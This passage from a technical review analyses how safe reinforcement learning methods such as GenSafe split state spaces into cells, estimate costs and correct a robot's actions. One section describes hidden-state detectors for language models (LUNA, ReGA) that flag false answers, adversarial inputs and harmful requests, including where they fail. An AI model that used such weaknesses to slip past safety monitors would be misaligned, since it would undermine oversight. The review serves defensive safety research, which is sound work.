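None of these methods uses the recorded costs to place the borders between cells. GenSafe fits its mixture to the coordinates alone. The quadcopter's grid is also placed without the safety labels, although the distance used to build its map includes a small penalty between safe and unsafe states. A border can therefore follow the edge of a hazard only if the arrangement of the points reflects that edge.

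Clustering works best when a gap separates the groups, because the border between them tends to fall in the gap. A solid wall could produce a gap, because the robot cannot pass through it. Safety-Gymnasium's hazards do not stop the robot, so its readings change smoothly as it crosses a hazard's rim, and there is no reason to expect a gap there. If the robot often drives along the rim, the points may be densest there. A mixture model would then probably centre a component on the rim, producing a cell that is half safe and half unsafe.

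More cells reduce this problem but require more samples everywhere, including in large regions where every state is safe. Doubling the number of intervals along both axes of a grid quadruples the number of cells but only about halves the share of cells that the boundary crosses. Adding borders only where the costs within a cell differ would use fewer samples.

### Splitting mixed cells

Adaptive splitting uses the recorded costs to divide the space into cells. It starts with a few large cells and looks for one that has plenty of samples and both safe and unsafe outcomes. It then tries different borders through that cell and keeps the one that makes the costs within each side most alike. The procedure repeats on the new cells and stops when a cell has too few samples or no border improves the result enough. A decision tree works the same way, testing one coordinate at a time, so its cells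 are rectangles of different sizes.

For binary costs, a common measure of disagreement in a cell is its total squared error, n p (1 − p), where n is the number of samples and p is the unsafe share. In the earlier example of a mixed cell, 60 of the 200 samples are unsafe, so the error is 200 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 42. A border that leaves 30 unsafe samples among 100 on each side does not reduce the error, since 21 + 21 = 42. A border near the edge of the hazard might leave 4 unsafe samples among 130 on one side and 56 among 70 on the other. The error then falls to 3.9 + 11.2 = 15.1, and two much more useful estimates, 0.03 and 0.8, replace the single estimate of 0.3.

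When the procedure tries hundreds of borders, it may also find one that separates the costs well only by chance. For example, a single collision that lasts several steps produces a tight group of unsafe points, and a split can put that one event in its own small cell while leaving similar dangerous states in a cell that looks safe. Setting a minimum number of samples per cell reduces this risk, as does checking each split on episodes not used to choose it, but both remedies need more examples of harm.

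Splitting also cannot separate states that the reduction has put at the same point. Splitting on the original readings instead of the map coordinates could avoid this, for instance by testing whether any hazard reading is above 0.9. A tree over 76 readings does not need the 10^76 cells of a grid, because it divides only the readings that help predict the cost. It still needs enough unsafe samples to identify those readings.

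Liu also uses splitting and merging, but with a different aim. The agent in that thesis switches a simulated car between levels of automation to keep the driver safe and comfortable. Liu uses hierarchical clustering to split the state space and recombine the parts, trains a separate agent for each cluster, and adds a master policy above them. The clusters keep all the original dimensions. Liu reports more efficient training and better performance than the baselines. These results support dividing up the learning, but they do not show whether the states in a cluster have similar safety costs.

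### Cells inside language models

*LUNA* (Song, Xie and colleagues, 2023), an earlier paper that shares three authors with GenSafe, applies a similar construction to language models. The state is the network's hidden state, the list of numbers it computes as it processes each token (a word or part of a word). *LUNA* reports 131,072 numbers per token for Llama-7b, reduces these with PCA, and divides the result into cells.

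They tried 180 settings. The grids had 5, 10 or 15 intervals in each of 3, 5 or 10 dimensions, so the smallest had 125 cells and the largest about 577 billion. For k-means and Gaussian mixtures, they kept between 512 and 2,048 dimensions and used 200, 400 or 600 clusters. To detect false answers, they gave each cell the average truthfulness of the answers that passed through it, much as GenSafe averages costs. They then scored a new answer by averaging the scores of the cells along its path. In one example, the claim that water vapour is denser than air scored 0.04, and the method flagged it as abnormal.

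Song and colleagues use the probability of each move from one cell to the next to detect adversarial inputs, which someone has altered to mislead the model, and text in an unfamiliar style. They report an AUROC of up to 0.83 for adversarial inputs. AUROC is the probability that the detector ranks a random abnormal input as more suspicious than a random normal one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

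That best result depended strongly on the choice of cells. Song and colleagues also tested whether the probabilities of moving between cells differed between normal and abnormal inputs. The share of settings with a statistically significant difference ranged from 20 per cent, for one model's answers to general-knowledge questions, to 64 per cent, for a code-writing task. Even a statistically significant difference may be too small for a useful detector.

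*ReGA* (Wei, Wu and Sun, 2025) uses far fewer cells for the narrower task of detecting harmful requests and replies. It takes hidden states from a middle layer of the model for 512 safe and 128 harmful texts, reduces them to 8 dimensions with PCA, and divides them into 32 cells with k-means, an average of 20 texts per cell. Each cell's score is the share of its texts that are safe. A second score measures how closely the moves between cells resemble those in safe text. The detector adds up both scores over the last three tokens.

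Across six models with about 7 billion parameters, the average AUROC was 0.975 for requests and 0.985 for whole conversations. The weakest model, Koala, reached 0.890 on requests. The cell scores alone averaged 0.920 on requests, so a good part of the performance came from the moves between cells. These figures are not directly comparable with LUNA's because the tasks differ.

The test texts came from the same two collections as the training texts, one of ordinary instructions and one of harmful requests, so the detector could have learned differences in style as well as in harmfulness. With the threshold that worked best on the training data, it caught an average of 87 per cent of harmful texts from other collections, but only 53 per cent for Koala. It accepted 97 per cent of harmless texts from other collections.

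Wei and colleagues say that PCA finds the directions that best distinguish safe from harmful text. Their formula, however, applies PCA to all the texts together without using the labels. The resulting directions separate the two groups only if harmfulness is one of the largest differences among the texts. This is likely in their case, because they chose the texts for that contrast, but a robot exploring a room has no such set of examples.

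Without such a contrast, clusters can match the labels poorly. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) used PCA to reduce the 2,880 numbers representing each sentence of a model's written reasoning to 100, then used k-means to divide the sentences into 12 clusters. It compared the clusters with independent labels for each sentence's role in the reasoning, not with safety labels. Their normalised mutual information was only 0.131, on a scale from 0 for unrelated groupings to 1 for identical ones. The study also tried HDBSCAN, which can leave points out of every cluster, and it left out 77.1 per cent of the sentences. At that rate, a safety method that treated all such points as unknown would provide little information about most states.

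Labels can also help to choose the number of cells. *Visualizing and Benchmarking LLM Factual Hallucination Tendencies via Internal State Analysis* (2026) describes a rule that scores each cluster by how far its rate of false answers is from 0 or 100 per cent, whichever is nearer. A rate of 20 per cent scores 20 and a rate of 95 per cent scores 5, so purer clusters have lower scores. Used alone, the rule favours too many cells because a cluster with one sample is always pure, so it would need a minimum cluster size or a check on new data. In that study the clusters showed no obvious pattern, although two had slightly higher rates of false answers than the rest.

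Hidden states may form clear groups that reflect something other than safety. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025) compares hidden states at the end of the user's instruction with those just after it, before the reply begins. The states group mainly by whether the instruction is harmful at the first position, and mainly by whether the model will refuse at the second. If a model is about to comply with a harmful request, cells built from states at the second position would tend to place that request with harmless ones.

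## Estimating a cell's cost and testing its uniformity

After dividing the state space into cells, a method must estimate each cell's cost, usually by averaging the costs recorded there. If states within a cell have different costs, that average depends on which of them the agent has visited and how often.

### The mean, the maximum and an upper bound

In GenSafe, Zhou and colleagues compute one average for each pair of a state cell x and an action cell u:

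c(x, u) = (sum of the costs recorded for the pair) / n(x, u), if n(x, u) > 0
c(x, u) = Δ, if n(x, u) = 0

Here n(x, u) is the number of samples for the pair, and Δ is a preset value for pairs the agent has never tried. Zhou and colleagues suggest about half the maximum cost of a single step, which is 0.5 when costs are 0 or 1. This is cautious when harm is rare, although they describe it as relatively neutral. On the Goal task, for example, PPO averaged 48.20 costly steps per 1,000, a rate of about 0.05, which is a tenth of Δ.

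The formula has nothing between complete ignorance and complete confidence. A single harmless step takes the estimate from 0.5 to 0, which is also its value after a thousand harmless steps. With 100 action cells, GenSafe would have an average of only two samples per pair after the first round, so many estimates would be this fragile. A standard remedy is to count Δ as m imaginary samples:

c(x, u) = (sum of the recorded costs + mΔ) / (n(x, u) + m)

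With m = 2, one harmless step lowers the estimate from 0.5 to 0.33, and twenty lower it to 0.05.

The table compares the plain mean with two more cautious estimates for a binary cost. The maximum is the highest cost recorded for the pair. The upper bound is the highest unsafe rate that would still give a 5 per cent chance of seeing as few unsafe samples as were recorded. The sample sizes are GenSafe's averages, which are 2 with 100 action cells, 22 with nine and 200 with none.

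| Unsafe samples | Mean | Maximum | Upper bound (95 per cent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.78 |
| 0 of 22 | 0 | 0 | 0.13 |
| 0 of 200 | 0 | 0 | 0.015 |
| 2 of 200 | 0.01 | 1 | 0.03 |
| 60 of 200 | 0.3 | 1 | 0.36 |

The mean suits the constraint in a CMDP, which limits the average cost. The maximum suits a robot that must never enter a hazard, because one unsafe sample rules out the whole cell. But the maximum never falls as samples accumulate. A cell with an unsafe rate of 1 per cent has a 10 per cent chance of a maximum of 1 after ten samples and an 87 per cent chance after 200. An agent that relied on the maximum would therefore gradually lose access to much of the floor.

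Only the upper bound differs between two harmless samples and 200. But it starts so high that after two samples per pair, almost no action would look acceptable.

The bound also assumes independent samples. If 22 harmless samples came from three passes through the cell, they might provide little more evidence than three independent samples, for which the bound is 0.63. The bound also applies to the cell's average, not to each state. After 200 harmless samples, the cell could still have a corner that the robot rarely enters and where harm is certain.

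### Keeping the unknown separate

In the quadcopter study, Zhou, Oguz and colleagues give each cell three belief masses that add up to 1, one each for safe, unsafe and unknown. The masses come from belief function theory, which extends ordinary probability by leaving part of the total uncommitted. The agent can act freely only while the safe mass of its current cell is above a threshold, so a lack of evidence restricts it just as evidence of danger does.

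Each simulated recovery attempt starts with masses of (0.6, 0, 0.4) if the drone recovered and (0, 0.6, 0.4) if it crashed. The 0.4 is unknown mass, which accounts for doubt about the simulator. Zhou, Oguz and colleagues combine the samples in a cell with a rule that gives more weight to samples with less unknown mass. All the simulated samples start with the same unknown mass, so the result is a plain average. Four recoveries and one crash give (0.48, 0.12, 0.4).

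The unknown mass stays at 0.4 however many simulations agree. This is reasonable, because running an inaccurate simulator more times does not make it accurate. No cell can therefore have a safe mass above 0.6 before any real data arrive, so the threshold has to be lower than that for the agent to act at all.

Cells with fewer than three simulated samples receive the default masses (0.05, 0.55, 0.4). This default is much more cautious than GenSafe's Δ. The drone can be this cautious because a corrective controller can take over in unfamiliar cells, whereas GenSafe's agent can only choose among its own actions.

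Real recoveries count separately. If n of them have started in a cell and n_safe succeeded, the masses are

unknown = β exp(−κ(n − 1))
safe = (n_safe / n) × (1 − unknown)
unsafe = 1 − safe − unknown

with β = 0.3 and a decay rate κ of 0.4. Suppose three recoveries succeeded and one failed. The unknown mass is 0.3 × exp(−1.2) = 0.09, the safe mass is 0.75 × 0.91 = 0.68, and the unsafe mass is 0.23.

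The unknown mass falls from 0.3 after one result to less than 0.01 after ten. This drop overstates the evidence from ten successes in a row, after which the 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate is still 0.26. The designer chooses β and κ, and they need not reflect the statistical uncertainty.

The same weighting rule then combines the simulated and real estimates. If s_1 and u_1 are the safe and unknown masses from simulation, and s_2 and u_2 those from real data, the combined safe mass is

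[ s_1(1 − u_1)u_2 + s_2(1 − u_2)u_1 ] / ( u_1 + u_2 − 2u_1u_2 )

In the example, u_1 is 0.4 and u_2 is 0.09, which gives the four real results 87 per cent of the weight. If the cell started with the cautious default, its safe mass rises from 0.05 to 0.60. If every simulated recovery there had succeeded, its safe mass would rise from 0.6 to 0.67. The four real results therefore reduce the difference between the two cases from 0.55 to 0.07.

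Zhou, Oguz and colleagues also use real results to revise the simulated ones. They repeat the recovery in the simulator from each real starting state and check whether the outcomes agree. A Gaussian process, a statistical model that attaches an uncertainty to each prediction, then estimates the probability of agreement at nearby states. If it predicts agreement with low uncertainty, the unknown mass of a simulated sample can fall from 0.4 to as little as 0.1. If it predicts disagreement with low uncertainty, a simulated success becomes evidence of danger. These revisions changed little in the experiment because the real results were too sparse in 12 dimensions to bring the uncertainty down.

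With enough real data, the masses approach the true proportions of successful and failed recoveries in the cell, but only for the states from which recoveries start. During learning, the corrective controller takes over when the safe mass is at or below the threshold. A cell wrongly rated safe never triggers the controller, so it collects no recoveries of its own. Only the Gaussian process could lower that cell's estimate, using results from nearby states. The experiment did not have this problem because it drew the starting states at random.

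### How the policy changes the mean

Selective visits affect GenSafe's averages too. Suppose one half of a cell is safe, with a cost of 0, and the other half is unsafe, with a cost of 1. If 10 per cent of the robot's visits to the cell are to the unsafe half, the mean cost is 0.1. After an update, the policy takes a shorter route to the goal, and 60 per cent of the visits are to the unsafe half. The mean rises to 0.6, although no state's cost has changed.

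GenSafe pools data from all the policies the agent has followed. Zhou and colleagues justify this because the cost function and the transition probabilities do not depend on the policy. The agent's action preferences do depend on the policy, so they estimate its current preferences from only the latest round of data.

The argument holds for individual states, but for cells only if they are uniform. In the example, pooling equal amounts of data from the two policies gives a mean of 0.35, which is too high for the old policy and too low for the new one. The agent follows the new policy, so it underestimates the danger by almost half.

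When visits shift within a cell, the mean cost can change by at most the range of costs in the cell multiplied by the share of visits that moved. Here the range is 1 and half the visits moved, so the change of 0.5 is the largest possible. If costs in the cell had ranged only from 0.2 to 0.3, the same shift could have changed the mean by at most 0.05, so pooling is safer when cells are more uniform.

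GenSafe also discards its oldest samples when storage is full. Zhou and colleagues introduced this limit to save memory and computation, but it also makes the averages follow the current policy more closely. Suppose the store holds five rounds of data, and each round contributes the same number of samples to a cell. If a policy change raises the cell's average cost from 0.1 to 0.6, the stored mean rises by 0.1 each round and takes five rounds to catch up.

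Discarding data creates a different risk if the policy changes in the other direction. Once the robot has learned to avoid the unsafe half of the cell, the store gradually fills with harmless samples and the mean falls towards 0. The estimate no longer discourages the robot from going back. If the robot stops using a pair of state and action cells, the estimate returns to Δ when the last sample is discarded, even if every sample had been a collision.

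Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri (2024), in *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL*, estimated costs differently, by training a neural network to classify states as safe or unsafe from an evaluator's labels. When they deleted older labels and kept only about two rounds, the agent became too cautious. They suggest that the network forgot part of what it had learned, and that only its underestimates of cost were then corrected. The agent visited regions where the network underestimated the cost and received new labels there, but it avoided regions where the network overestimated the cost, so those errors remained.

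### Testing whether cells are uniform

A cell is uniform if, for a given action, every state in it has the same expected cost. The recorded costs alone are not enough to tell whether a cell is uniform. If 30 per cent of its samples are unsafe, giving a mean cost of 0.3, every state may carry a 30 per cent risk, or 30 per cent of the visits may have been to states where harm is certain. The cell is uniform only in the first case. In Safety-Gymnasium, the robot's position determines the cost from hazards, so a cell with both safe and unsafe samples is almost certainly mixed. On a real floor, where wheels slip, some of the variation would be due to chance.

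The most useful general test is held-out error. It computes the cell means from some episodes and checks them on others, for example by averaging the squared difference between the predicted and recorded cost. The cell means should give a lower error than a single overall mean. The split has to keep each episode whole, because consecutive steps are so alike that placing them on both sides would make the cells seem more accurate than they are.

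Testing the means on a later round of training is harder and more informative. If they predict costs well in new episodes from the same policy but poorly after the policy changes, a likely cause is that the policy now visits different states within mixed cells.

Held-out error still reflects both chance and the mixing of states with different risks in one cell. To separate the two, one can try to predict the remaining errors from the original readings. If the hazard readings help predict which of a cell's samples are unsafe, and still do on new episodes, the states in that cell have different risks. If none of the 76 readings helps, the variation may be chance, or the tool used to look for a pattern may be too weak.

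A simpler measure is the share of mixed cells, those with at least one safe and one unsafe sample. But cells with few samples often look unmixed by chance, and a cell with one unsafe sample in 200 counts the same as a cell with 100 in 200. For safety, it is more useful to know how many unsafe samples lie in cells that the agent would treat as acceptable.

Another common measure is the share of the variance in cost that the cells explain:

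R² = Σ_j w_j (p_j − p)² / [ p(1 − p) ]

where w_j is the share of visits that go to cell j, p_j is its unsafe rate and p is the overall unsafe rate. The value is 0 if every cell has the same rate and 1 if every cell is entirely safe or entirely unsafe.

This measure can be low even when the cells are useful. Suppose the robot visits two cells equally often and their unsafe rates are 0.01 and 0.19. The overall rate is 0.1, and each cell differs from it by 0.09. The variance between the cells is 0.09² = 0.0081, and the total variance is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. The cells explain only 9 per cent of the variance, yet one is 19 times as dangerous as the other. The cells could even be perfectly uniform, with every state in a cell carrying the same risk, because the remaining variance could come entirely from chance.

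A high share of explained variance can be equally misleading. If 10 per cent of visits go to a cell where harm is certain and the rest go to a cell with an unsafe rate of 0.01, the cells explain 91 per cent of the variance, but one in twelve unsafe steps occurs in the cell that looks safe.

Accuracy, the share of correct predictions, is a worse guide when unsafe events are rare. If an agent incurs a cost on 25 of 1,000 steps, the limit used by Ji and colleagues, predicting that every step is safe is 97.5 per cent accurate. In the example with rates of 0.01 and 0.19, predicting "safe" everywhere is 90 per cent accurate but catches no unsafe steps. Raising an alarm throughout the more dangerous cell catches 95 per cent of the unsafe steps, but accuracy drops to 59 per cent because 81 per cent of the alarms are false.

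A fair test should therefore report the share of unsafe steps that the cells flag, the share of alarms that are false, and the number of separate unsafe events. If each collision lasts ten steps, 500 unsafe steps come from only 50 collisions, and many of the 100 cells will contain none.

### The evidence for GenSafe's cells

The main text of GenSafe doesn't report held-out error, the share of mixed cells or any other measure of variation within cells. Zhou and colleagues rely on their t-SNE plot of the Button task as evidence that states close together on the map have similar costs.

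One plot colours the points by cost and another colours the same points by cell, but the main text does not report how cost and cell relate. A patch of unsafe points might fill three cells exactly or spread across the edges of ten. Checking this would need no new data, since GenSafe already stores each sample's cell and cost.

Even a perfect match on these plots would leave some questions open. The plots do not show actions, although GenSafe estimates a separate cost for each action cell. Their coordinates come from t-SNE, not from the network that places new states. They cover only the first round, so they cannot show whether the averages remain valid after the policy changes.

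The main text refers to a supplement for notation, the steps of t-SNE, task descriptions, parameters and more detailed reward and cost curves, but does not mention that the supplement includes a test of the cells. GenSafe reduces violations in benchmarks, but this is only indirect evidence that its cells are uniform, because mixed cells can also reduce violations if the agent is cautious enough about them.

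### Learning from labels on whole trajectories

All the estimates so far require a cost for every step, but a person supervising a robot may find it much easier to watch a whole run and say whether anything unsafe happened. A "safe" label means every step in the run was safe, while an "unsafe" label means only that at least one step was unsafe, not which one.

Chirra and colleagues developed a method for learning costs from such labels. After each round of training, an evaluator watches some of the agent's trajectories, divided into segments of a chosen length, and labels a segment unsafe if it contains any unsafe state. A segment can be one step or a whole episode. If p(s, a) is the estimated probability that a state and action are safe, the probability that a segment of k steps is safe is

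p(s_1, a_1) × p(s_2, a_2) × … × p(s_k, a_k)

The most direct way to choose p, making the labels as likely as possible, is unstable because it multiplies many probabilities together. If each of 500 steps is 99 per cent likely to be safe, the product is about 0.007. Chirra and colleagues found that the training gradients either vanished or exploded.

They instead copy each segment's label to all of its steps and train an ordinary classifier on the result. Many of the labels are wrong, because the harmless steps in an unsafe segment also count as unsafe. With enough data, the classifier's best estimate is

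p(s, a) = g(s, a) / [ g(s, a) + b(s, a) ]

where g and b measure how often the state and action occur in safe and unsafe segments. The learned cost is 1 if p is below one half and 0 otherwise.

If the labels are correct, an unsafe state never occurs in a safe segment, so its g is zero and it always receives a cost of 1. A safe state receives the wrong cost if it occurs more often in unsafe segments than in safe ones. All the errors are therefore overestimates, and Chirra and colleagues prove that a policy within the limit on the learned cost is also within the limit on the true cost. The proof assumes that the feedback covers every state and that the classifier reaches its best estimate.

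The overestimates can be large. Suppose every episode starts in the same state and 60 per cent of episodes include a collision. With labels for whole episodes, 60 per cent of the segments containing the starting state are unsafe, so that state receives a cost of 1 even though no collision ever happens there. Shorter segments reduce the problem, but only single-step labels are guaranteed to remove it.

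The guarantee would not hold if the method were applied directly to cells. A mixed cell can occur in a safe segment, because the robot may have visited only the safe part of the cell. If this happens more often than not, the method assigns a cost of 0 to the whole cell, including its unsafe states. It then underestimates danger, an error the proof rules out for individual states.

Chirra and colleagues use cells for another purpose, to choose which trajectories to show the evaluator. They multiply each state by a random matrix and keep only the signs of the results, and states with the same signs share a cell. The evaluator sees a trajectory only if it contains enough states from cells absent from earlier feedback. In one comparison, about 1,950 trajectories chosen this way gave better results than 2,000 chosen at random or by the classifier's uncertainty. Cells used this way don't need uniform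 costs, although a dangerous state in a familiar cell might not prompt a new request for feedback.

They tested the method on 11 benchmark tasks and three driving scenarios. The comparison below is with PPO-Lagrangian, a version of PPO that adjusts a penalty during training to meet the cost limit. PPO-Lagrangian had access to the true cost. The results for the learned cost are averages over six runs, while those for the true cost come from the best run.

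| Task | Steps per label | Reward, learned cost | Reward, known cost | Safety with learned cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point Circle | 500 | 36.42 | 45.26 | 1.9 per cent of steps unsafe |
| Car Circle | 500 | 9.37 | 14.34 | 0.54 per cent of steps unsafe |
| Walker2d | 1,000 | 2,783 | 2,947 | 0.05 per cent of steps unsafe |
| Point Goal | 1 | 24.65 | 26.16 | cost of 35.08, limit 40 |
| Car Goal | 1 | 24.28 | 27.37 | cost of 41.25, limit 40 |

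On seven of the 11 tasks, the agent with the learned cost earned at least about 80 per cent of the reward of the best run with the known cost. Whole-episode labels worked well on seven tasks with simple rules, such as a boundary the robot must not cross or a speed limit. Point Circle needed only about 890 labels.

The Goal and Push tasks, in which the robot moves among hazards, needed a label for every step. Contact with an obstacle is so brief that a label for a long segment gives little indication of where the harm occurred. In Point Goal, the evaluator received about 7,900 trajectories of 1,000 steps each, which required 7.9 million labels. A program generated them from the true cost function, since no human could have labeled so many steps. Chirra and colleagues acknowledge that real feedback would also be noisier. If a person labels even one unsafe segment safe, the assumption behind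 their guarantee no longer holds.

Ray and colleagues conjectured that learned costs would transfer to another robot, and Chirra and colleagues found that they did. They trained a cost function with the simple Point robot, leaving out the readings of its own motion, and then used it to train a four-legged robot called Doggo. On the Goal task, Doggo averaged a reward of 1.20 and a cost of 37.31, compared with 1.45 and 40.86 when it trained with the true cost. Chirra and colleagues chose by hand to leave out the motion readings, which works here because the costs depend on the robot's surroundings but would fail for a rule about speed.

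Low and Kumar note that the method of Chirra and colleagues assumes a known cost threshold and a known number of constraints. Their own later method, TraCeS, needs neither and learns from occasional labels on whole trajectories. It divides responsibility for a violation among the steps but does not try to recover each step's true cost. An agent can train on this signal, but a cell's average would no longer be a rate of harm that one could check against recorded events.

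In *Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Trajectory Classification*, Gong, Kumar and Varakantham (2025) train a policy without using a cost for each state. They first sort a fixed collection of recorded trajectories by total cost and reward. Safe trajectories with high rewards count as desirable, while unsafe ones and safe ones with low rewards count as undesirable. They then train the policy directly to make the desirable trajectories likely and the undesirable ones unlikely.

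They tested this on 38 tasks from three collections, and cost as a fraction of the limit averaged 0.92, 0.52 and 0.55 in the three. Of the seven other methods tested, only imitation of the safe trajectories also stayed within the limit on average in every collection, and it earned less reward in each. The labels came from recorded costs, not from a person, and the agent collected no data of its own. The method produces a policy but no cost estimate for any state or cell, so it offers no way to check an individual action before the agent takes it.

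## Predicting later costs and correcting actions

A robot heading for a hazard incurs no cost until it crosses the edge, so the average cost of its current cell may not indicate the danger ahead. GenSafe also estimates which cell each action leads to and which actions the agent tends to choose. Together with the cell costs, these estimates form a reduced-order Markov decision process (ROMDP), a small finite model that predicts the cost return of an action before the agent takes it.

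### Moves between cells

For each state cell x and action cell u, GenSafe counts how often the next state fell into each cell x′ and divides by the number of samples for the pair:

T(x, u, x′) = n(x, u, x′) / n(x, u)

If 20 of 200 samples for a cell-action pair ended in cell 7, the estimated probability of moving there is 0.1. If the agent has never tried the pair, every cell receives the same probability, 1/k, where k is the number of cells. With 100 cells, the estimate gives each cell a 1 per cent chance, including cells that the robot could not reach in one step.

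The agent's choice of actions comes from a similar count:

P(u | x) = n_e(x, u) / n_e(x)

Here n_e counts only samples from the latest epoch, the round of 20,000 steps between two policy updates. If the agent did not visit the cell in that epoch, all action cells are equally likely. The estimate still lags behind the policy because GenSafe builds the ROMDP just before the policy update and may keep the same ROMDP for several epochs to save computation.

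The model assumes that the robot's next cell depends only on its current cell and action. A robot driving towards a hazard and one at the same position reversing away from it differ mainly in velocity, which makes up only a few of the 76 readings, so t-SNE may well place them together. If they share a cell and each accounts for half of the visits to it, the model predicts a 50 per cent chance of reaching the hazard for both, although the true chances may be close to 100 and 0 per cent.

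### The cost return of each cell

The cost return from a cell, V(x), is the expected cost of the next step plus the discounted cost return from wherever that step leads. This relationship is the Bellman equation:

V(x) = Σ_u P(u | x) [ c(x, u) + γ Σ_x′ T(x, u, x′) V(x′) ]

Since V appears on both sides, GenSafe solves the equation by iteration. It starts with every V(x) at zero, then repeatedly recomputes them all from the right-hand side until the largest change in a sweep falls below a small tolerance. Zhou and colleagues average over the actions because they want to predict what the current policy will do, whereas the standard method, value iteration, assumes that the agent picks the best action in each state.

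A model with two cells and a discount factor of 0.9 illustrates this. Cell 1 is open floor with a cost of 0. Under the current policy, the robot moves from there to cell 2 with probability 0.1 and otherwise stays. Cell 2 is a hazard with a cost of 1, and the robot leaves it for cell 1 with probability 0.5. The equations are

V(1) = 0 + 0.9 × [ 0.9 V(1) + 0.1 V(2) ]
V(2) = 1 + 0.9 × [ 0.5 V(1) + 0.5 V(2) ]

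The first sweep gives V(1) = 0 and V(2) = 1, the second gives 0.09 and 1.49, and the third gives 0.21 and 1.76. After fifty sweeps, both values are within 0.01 of the solution, V(1) = 1.41 and V(2) = 2.97. Cell 1 has no cost of its own, so its value of 1.41 comes entirely from later visits to the hazard.

Now suppose the robot in cell 1 is considering a shortcut that leads to cell 2 with probability 0.4. The predicted cost return is

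0 + 0.9 × (0.6 × 1.41 + 0.4 × 2.97) = 1.83

GenSafe rejects the shortcut at a threshold of 1.6. It would accept any costless action in cell 1 that has at most a 24 per cent chance of reaching the hazard.

The figure of 1.83 applies if the robot takes the shortcut once and then returns to its usual behaviour. If it took the shortcut every time it was in cell 1, the cost returns would rise to 3.96 and 5.05. GenSafe would detect this only after an epoch of such behaviour, when it next estimated the policy.

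In cell 2, no action can meet the threshold. Even an action that is certain to lead back to cell 1 has a predicted cost return of 1 + 0.9 × 1.41 = 2.27. GenSafe's main text does not specify what the agent should do in this case, although a robot inside a hazard especially needs guidance. One reasonable rule would be to choose the action with the lowest predicted cost return.

Most real choices differ by much less than the shortcut and the usual behaviour do. A time step is short, so the robot usually ends in the same cell whichever action it takes. If one action reaches the hazard with probability 0.10 and another with probability 0.12, their predicted cost returns are 1.41 and 1.43. With 22 samples for each pair, the standard error of such a probability is about 0.06, three times the difference between the two probabilities. In the first epochs, the ROMDP can therefore identify very dangerous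 actions but can hardly rank the rest.

### Choosing a corrected action

At each step, the policy proposes an action a_t. GenSafe then looks for the closest action a, in state cell x and action cell u, that meets two limits:

minimise ‖a − a_t‖²
subject to c(x, u) ≤ d_s
and c(x, u) + γ Σ_x′ T(x, u, x′) V(x′) ≤ d

The first limit applies to the immediate cost and the second to the cost return. If the proposed action meets both limits, it stays unchanged. The second limit applies in every state the robot reaches, so it is stricter than the constraint in a CMDP, which restricts only the average cost return over starting states.

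Zhou and colleagues suggest setting d_s by dividing d by the number of steps over which costs matter. If d is 25 and the horizon is 100 steps, d_s is 0.25. This threshold would block an action if 30 per cent of its samples were unsafe but allow it at 20 per cent, even if the action is certain to cause harm in a fifth of the cell. With a horizon of 1,000 steps, d_s would be 0.025, and one unsafe sample in 22 would block the action.

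They also advise setting d_s below Δ, the default cost of untried pairs. Every untried action then fails the first limit, so the agent mostly repeats what it has already done. Δ is therefore much less neutral than it looks at half the maximum cost. A pair also stays blocked after GenSafe has discarded all of that pair's samples, which is useful if those samples were collisions. But if the agent happened not to try a harmless action in the first epoch, the correction discourages it from learning that the action is harmless.

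GenSafe corrects single actions instead of the whole policy because errors in the ROMDP accumulate over long predictions. But the second limit still depends on long predictions. If γ is 0.99, costs at least 100 steps ahead make up 37 per cent of the total weight in V.

Many optimisation methods search for the best action by following a gradient, the direction in which a function changes fastest. Here the predicted costs are constant within each action cell and jump at its borders, so the gradient is zero inside the cells and undefined at the jumps. Zhou and colleagues therefore use particle swarm optimisation, which needs only the value of each candidate action. It scatters candidates, called particles, and repeatedly moves each one towards a mixture of the best point it has visited and the best point visited by the whole swarm. Random factors in each move help the particles to explore. The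 search may miss the best action, and it has to run at every time step.

For a robot with two controls, a swarm seems unnecessary. Each action cell is a rectangle, so the agent can find the closest action in a cell by limiting each control to that cell's range. With nine action cells, finding the exact answer would take at most nine distance comparisons. Zhou and colleagues name computation, including the action corrections, as a major limitation of GenSafe and suggest making the limits differentiable. An exact search over rectangles would be simpler, but it would not work for action cells built with t-SNE or reduce the computation needed to build the ROMDP.

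A less obvious drawback of choosing the smallest change is that it may have little effect. Suppose both controls run from −1 to 1, with cell borders at −0.33 and 0.33. The robot proposes 0.9 for driving and 0.2 for turning, and GenSafe rejects that action cell but accepts the neighbouring one with sharper turns. The closest acceptable action keeps driving at 0.9 and raises turning to just over 0.33. The robot then turns slightly more than it proposed and will probably end up in almost the same place.

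When GenSafe corrects an action, it moves the action to the edge of another cell, because the closest point in that cell is always on its edge. Actions there are among the least typical of the samples used for the cell's estimate. Moving to the centre of an acceptable cell would make the prediction more reliable, but it would change the action more.

### Switching the correction off

GenSafe doesn't correct actions during the first epoch because it needs that epoch's data to build the ROMDP. The robot's first 20,000 steps are therefore as dangerous as they would be without GenSafe.

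Later, the correction can become a hindrance. More data reduce the sampling error in each cell but cannot restore the information lost in the reduction to two dimensions, while the main algorithm's neural network keeps improving. GenSafe therefore monitors the training loss of the network that predicts the cost return. It stops correcting actions when the loss falls below one threshold and resumes when it exceeds a second. Zhou and colleagues recommend a gap between the two thresholds to prevent constant switching, which could destabilise learning. They add that the number of epochs or the average cost could be used instead of the loss.

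The network can have a low loss without being able to detect danger. If the correction keeps the robot away from hazards, most cost returns are close to zero, so a network that always predicts a low cost will have a small loss. The correction could then switch off before the network has learned to replace it, and would resume only after the robot started colliding again and the loss rose.

### Results on eight tasks

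Zhou and colleagues tested GenSafe on eight Safety-Gymnasium tasks: two levels each of Circle and Button, plus Goal, Push, Swimmer and Hopper. They ran four constrained algorithms (PPO-Lagrangian, FOCOPS, CUP and WCSAC) with and without GenSafe. They also ran plain PPO, PPO-Lagrangian with a neural cost estimator in place of the ROMDP, and an earlier safety layer from *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces* (Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018). Each of the eleven methods ran on every task with five random seeds.

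The main measure was the average number of constraint violations per epoch over the first 30 epochs, or 600,000 steps. GenSafe reduced it for all four algorithms on all eight tasks. Such a consistent result is unlikely to be due to chance, even though the 32 comparisons are not independent, since they share tasks and the same correction method.

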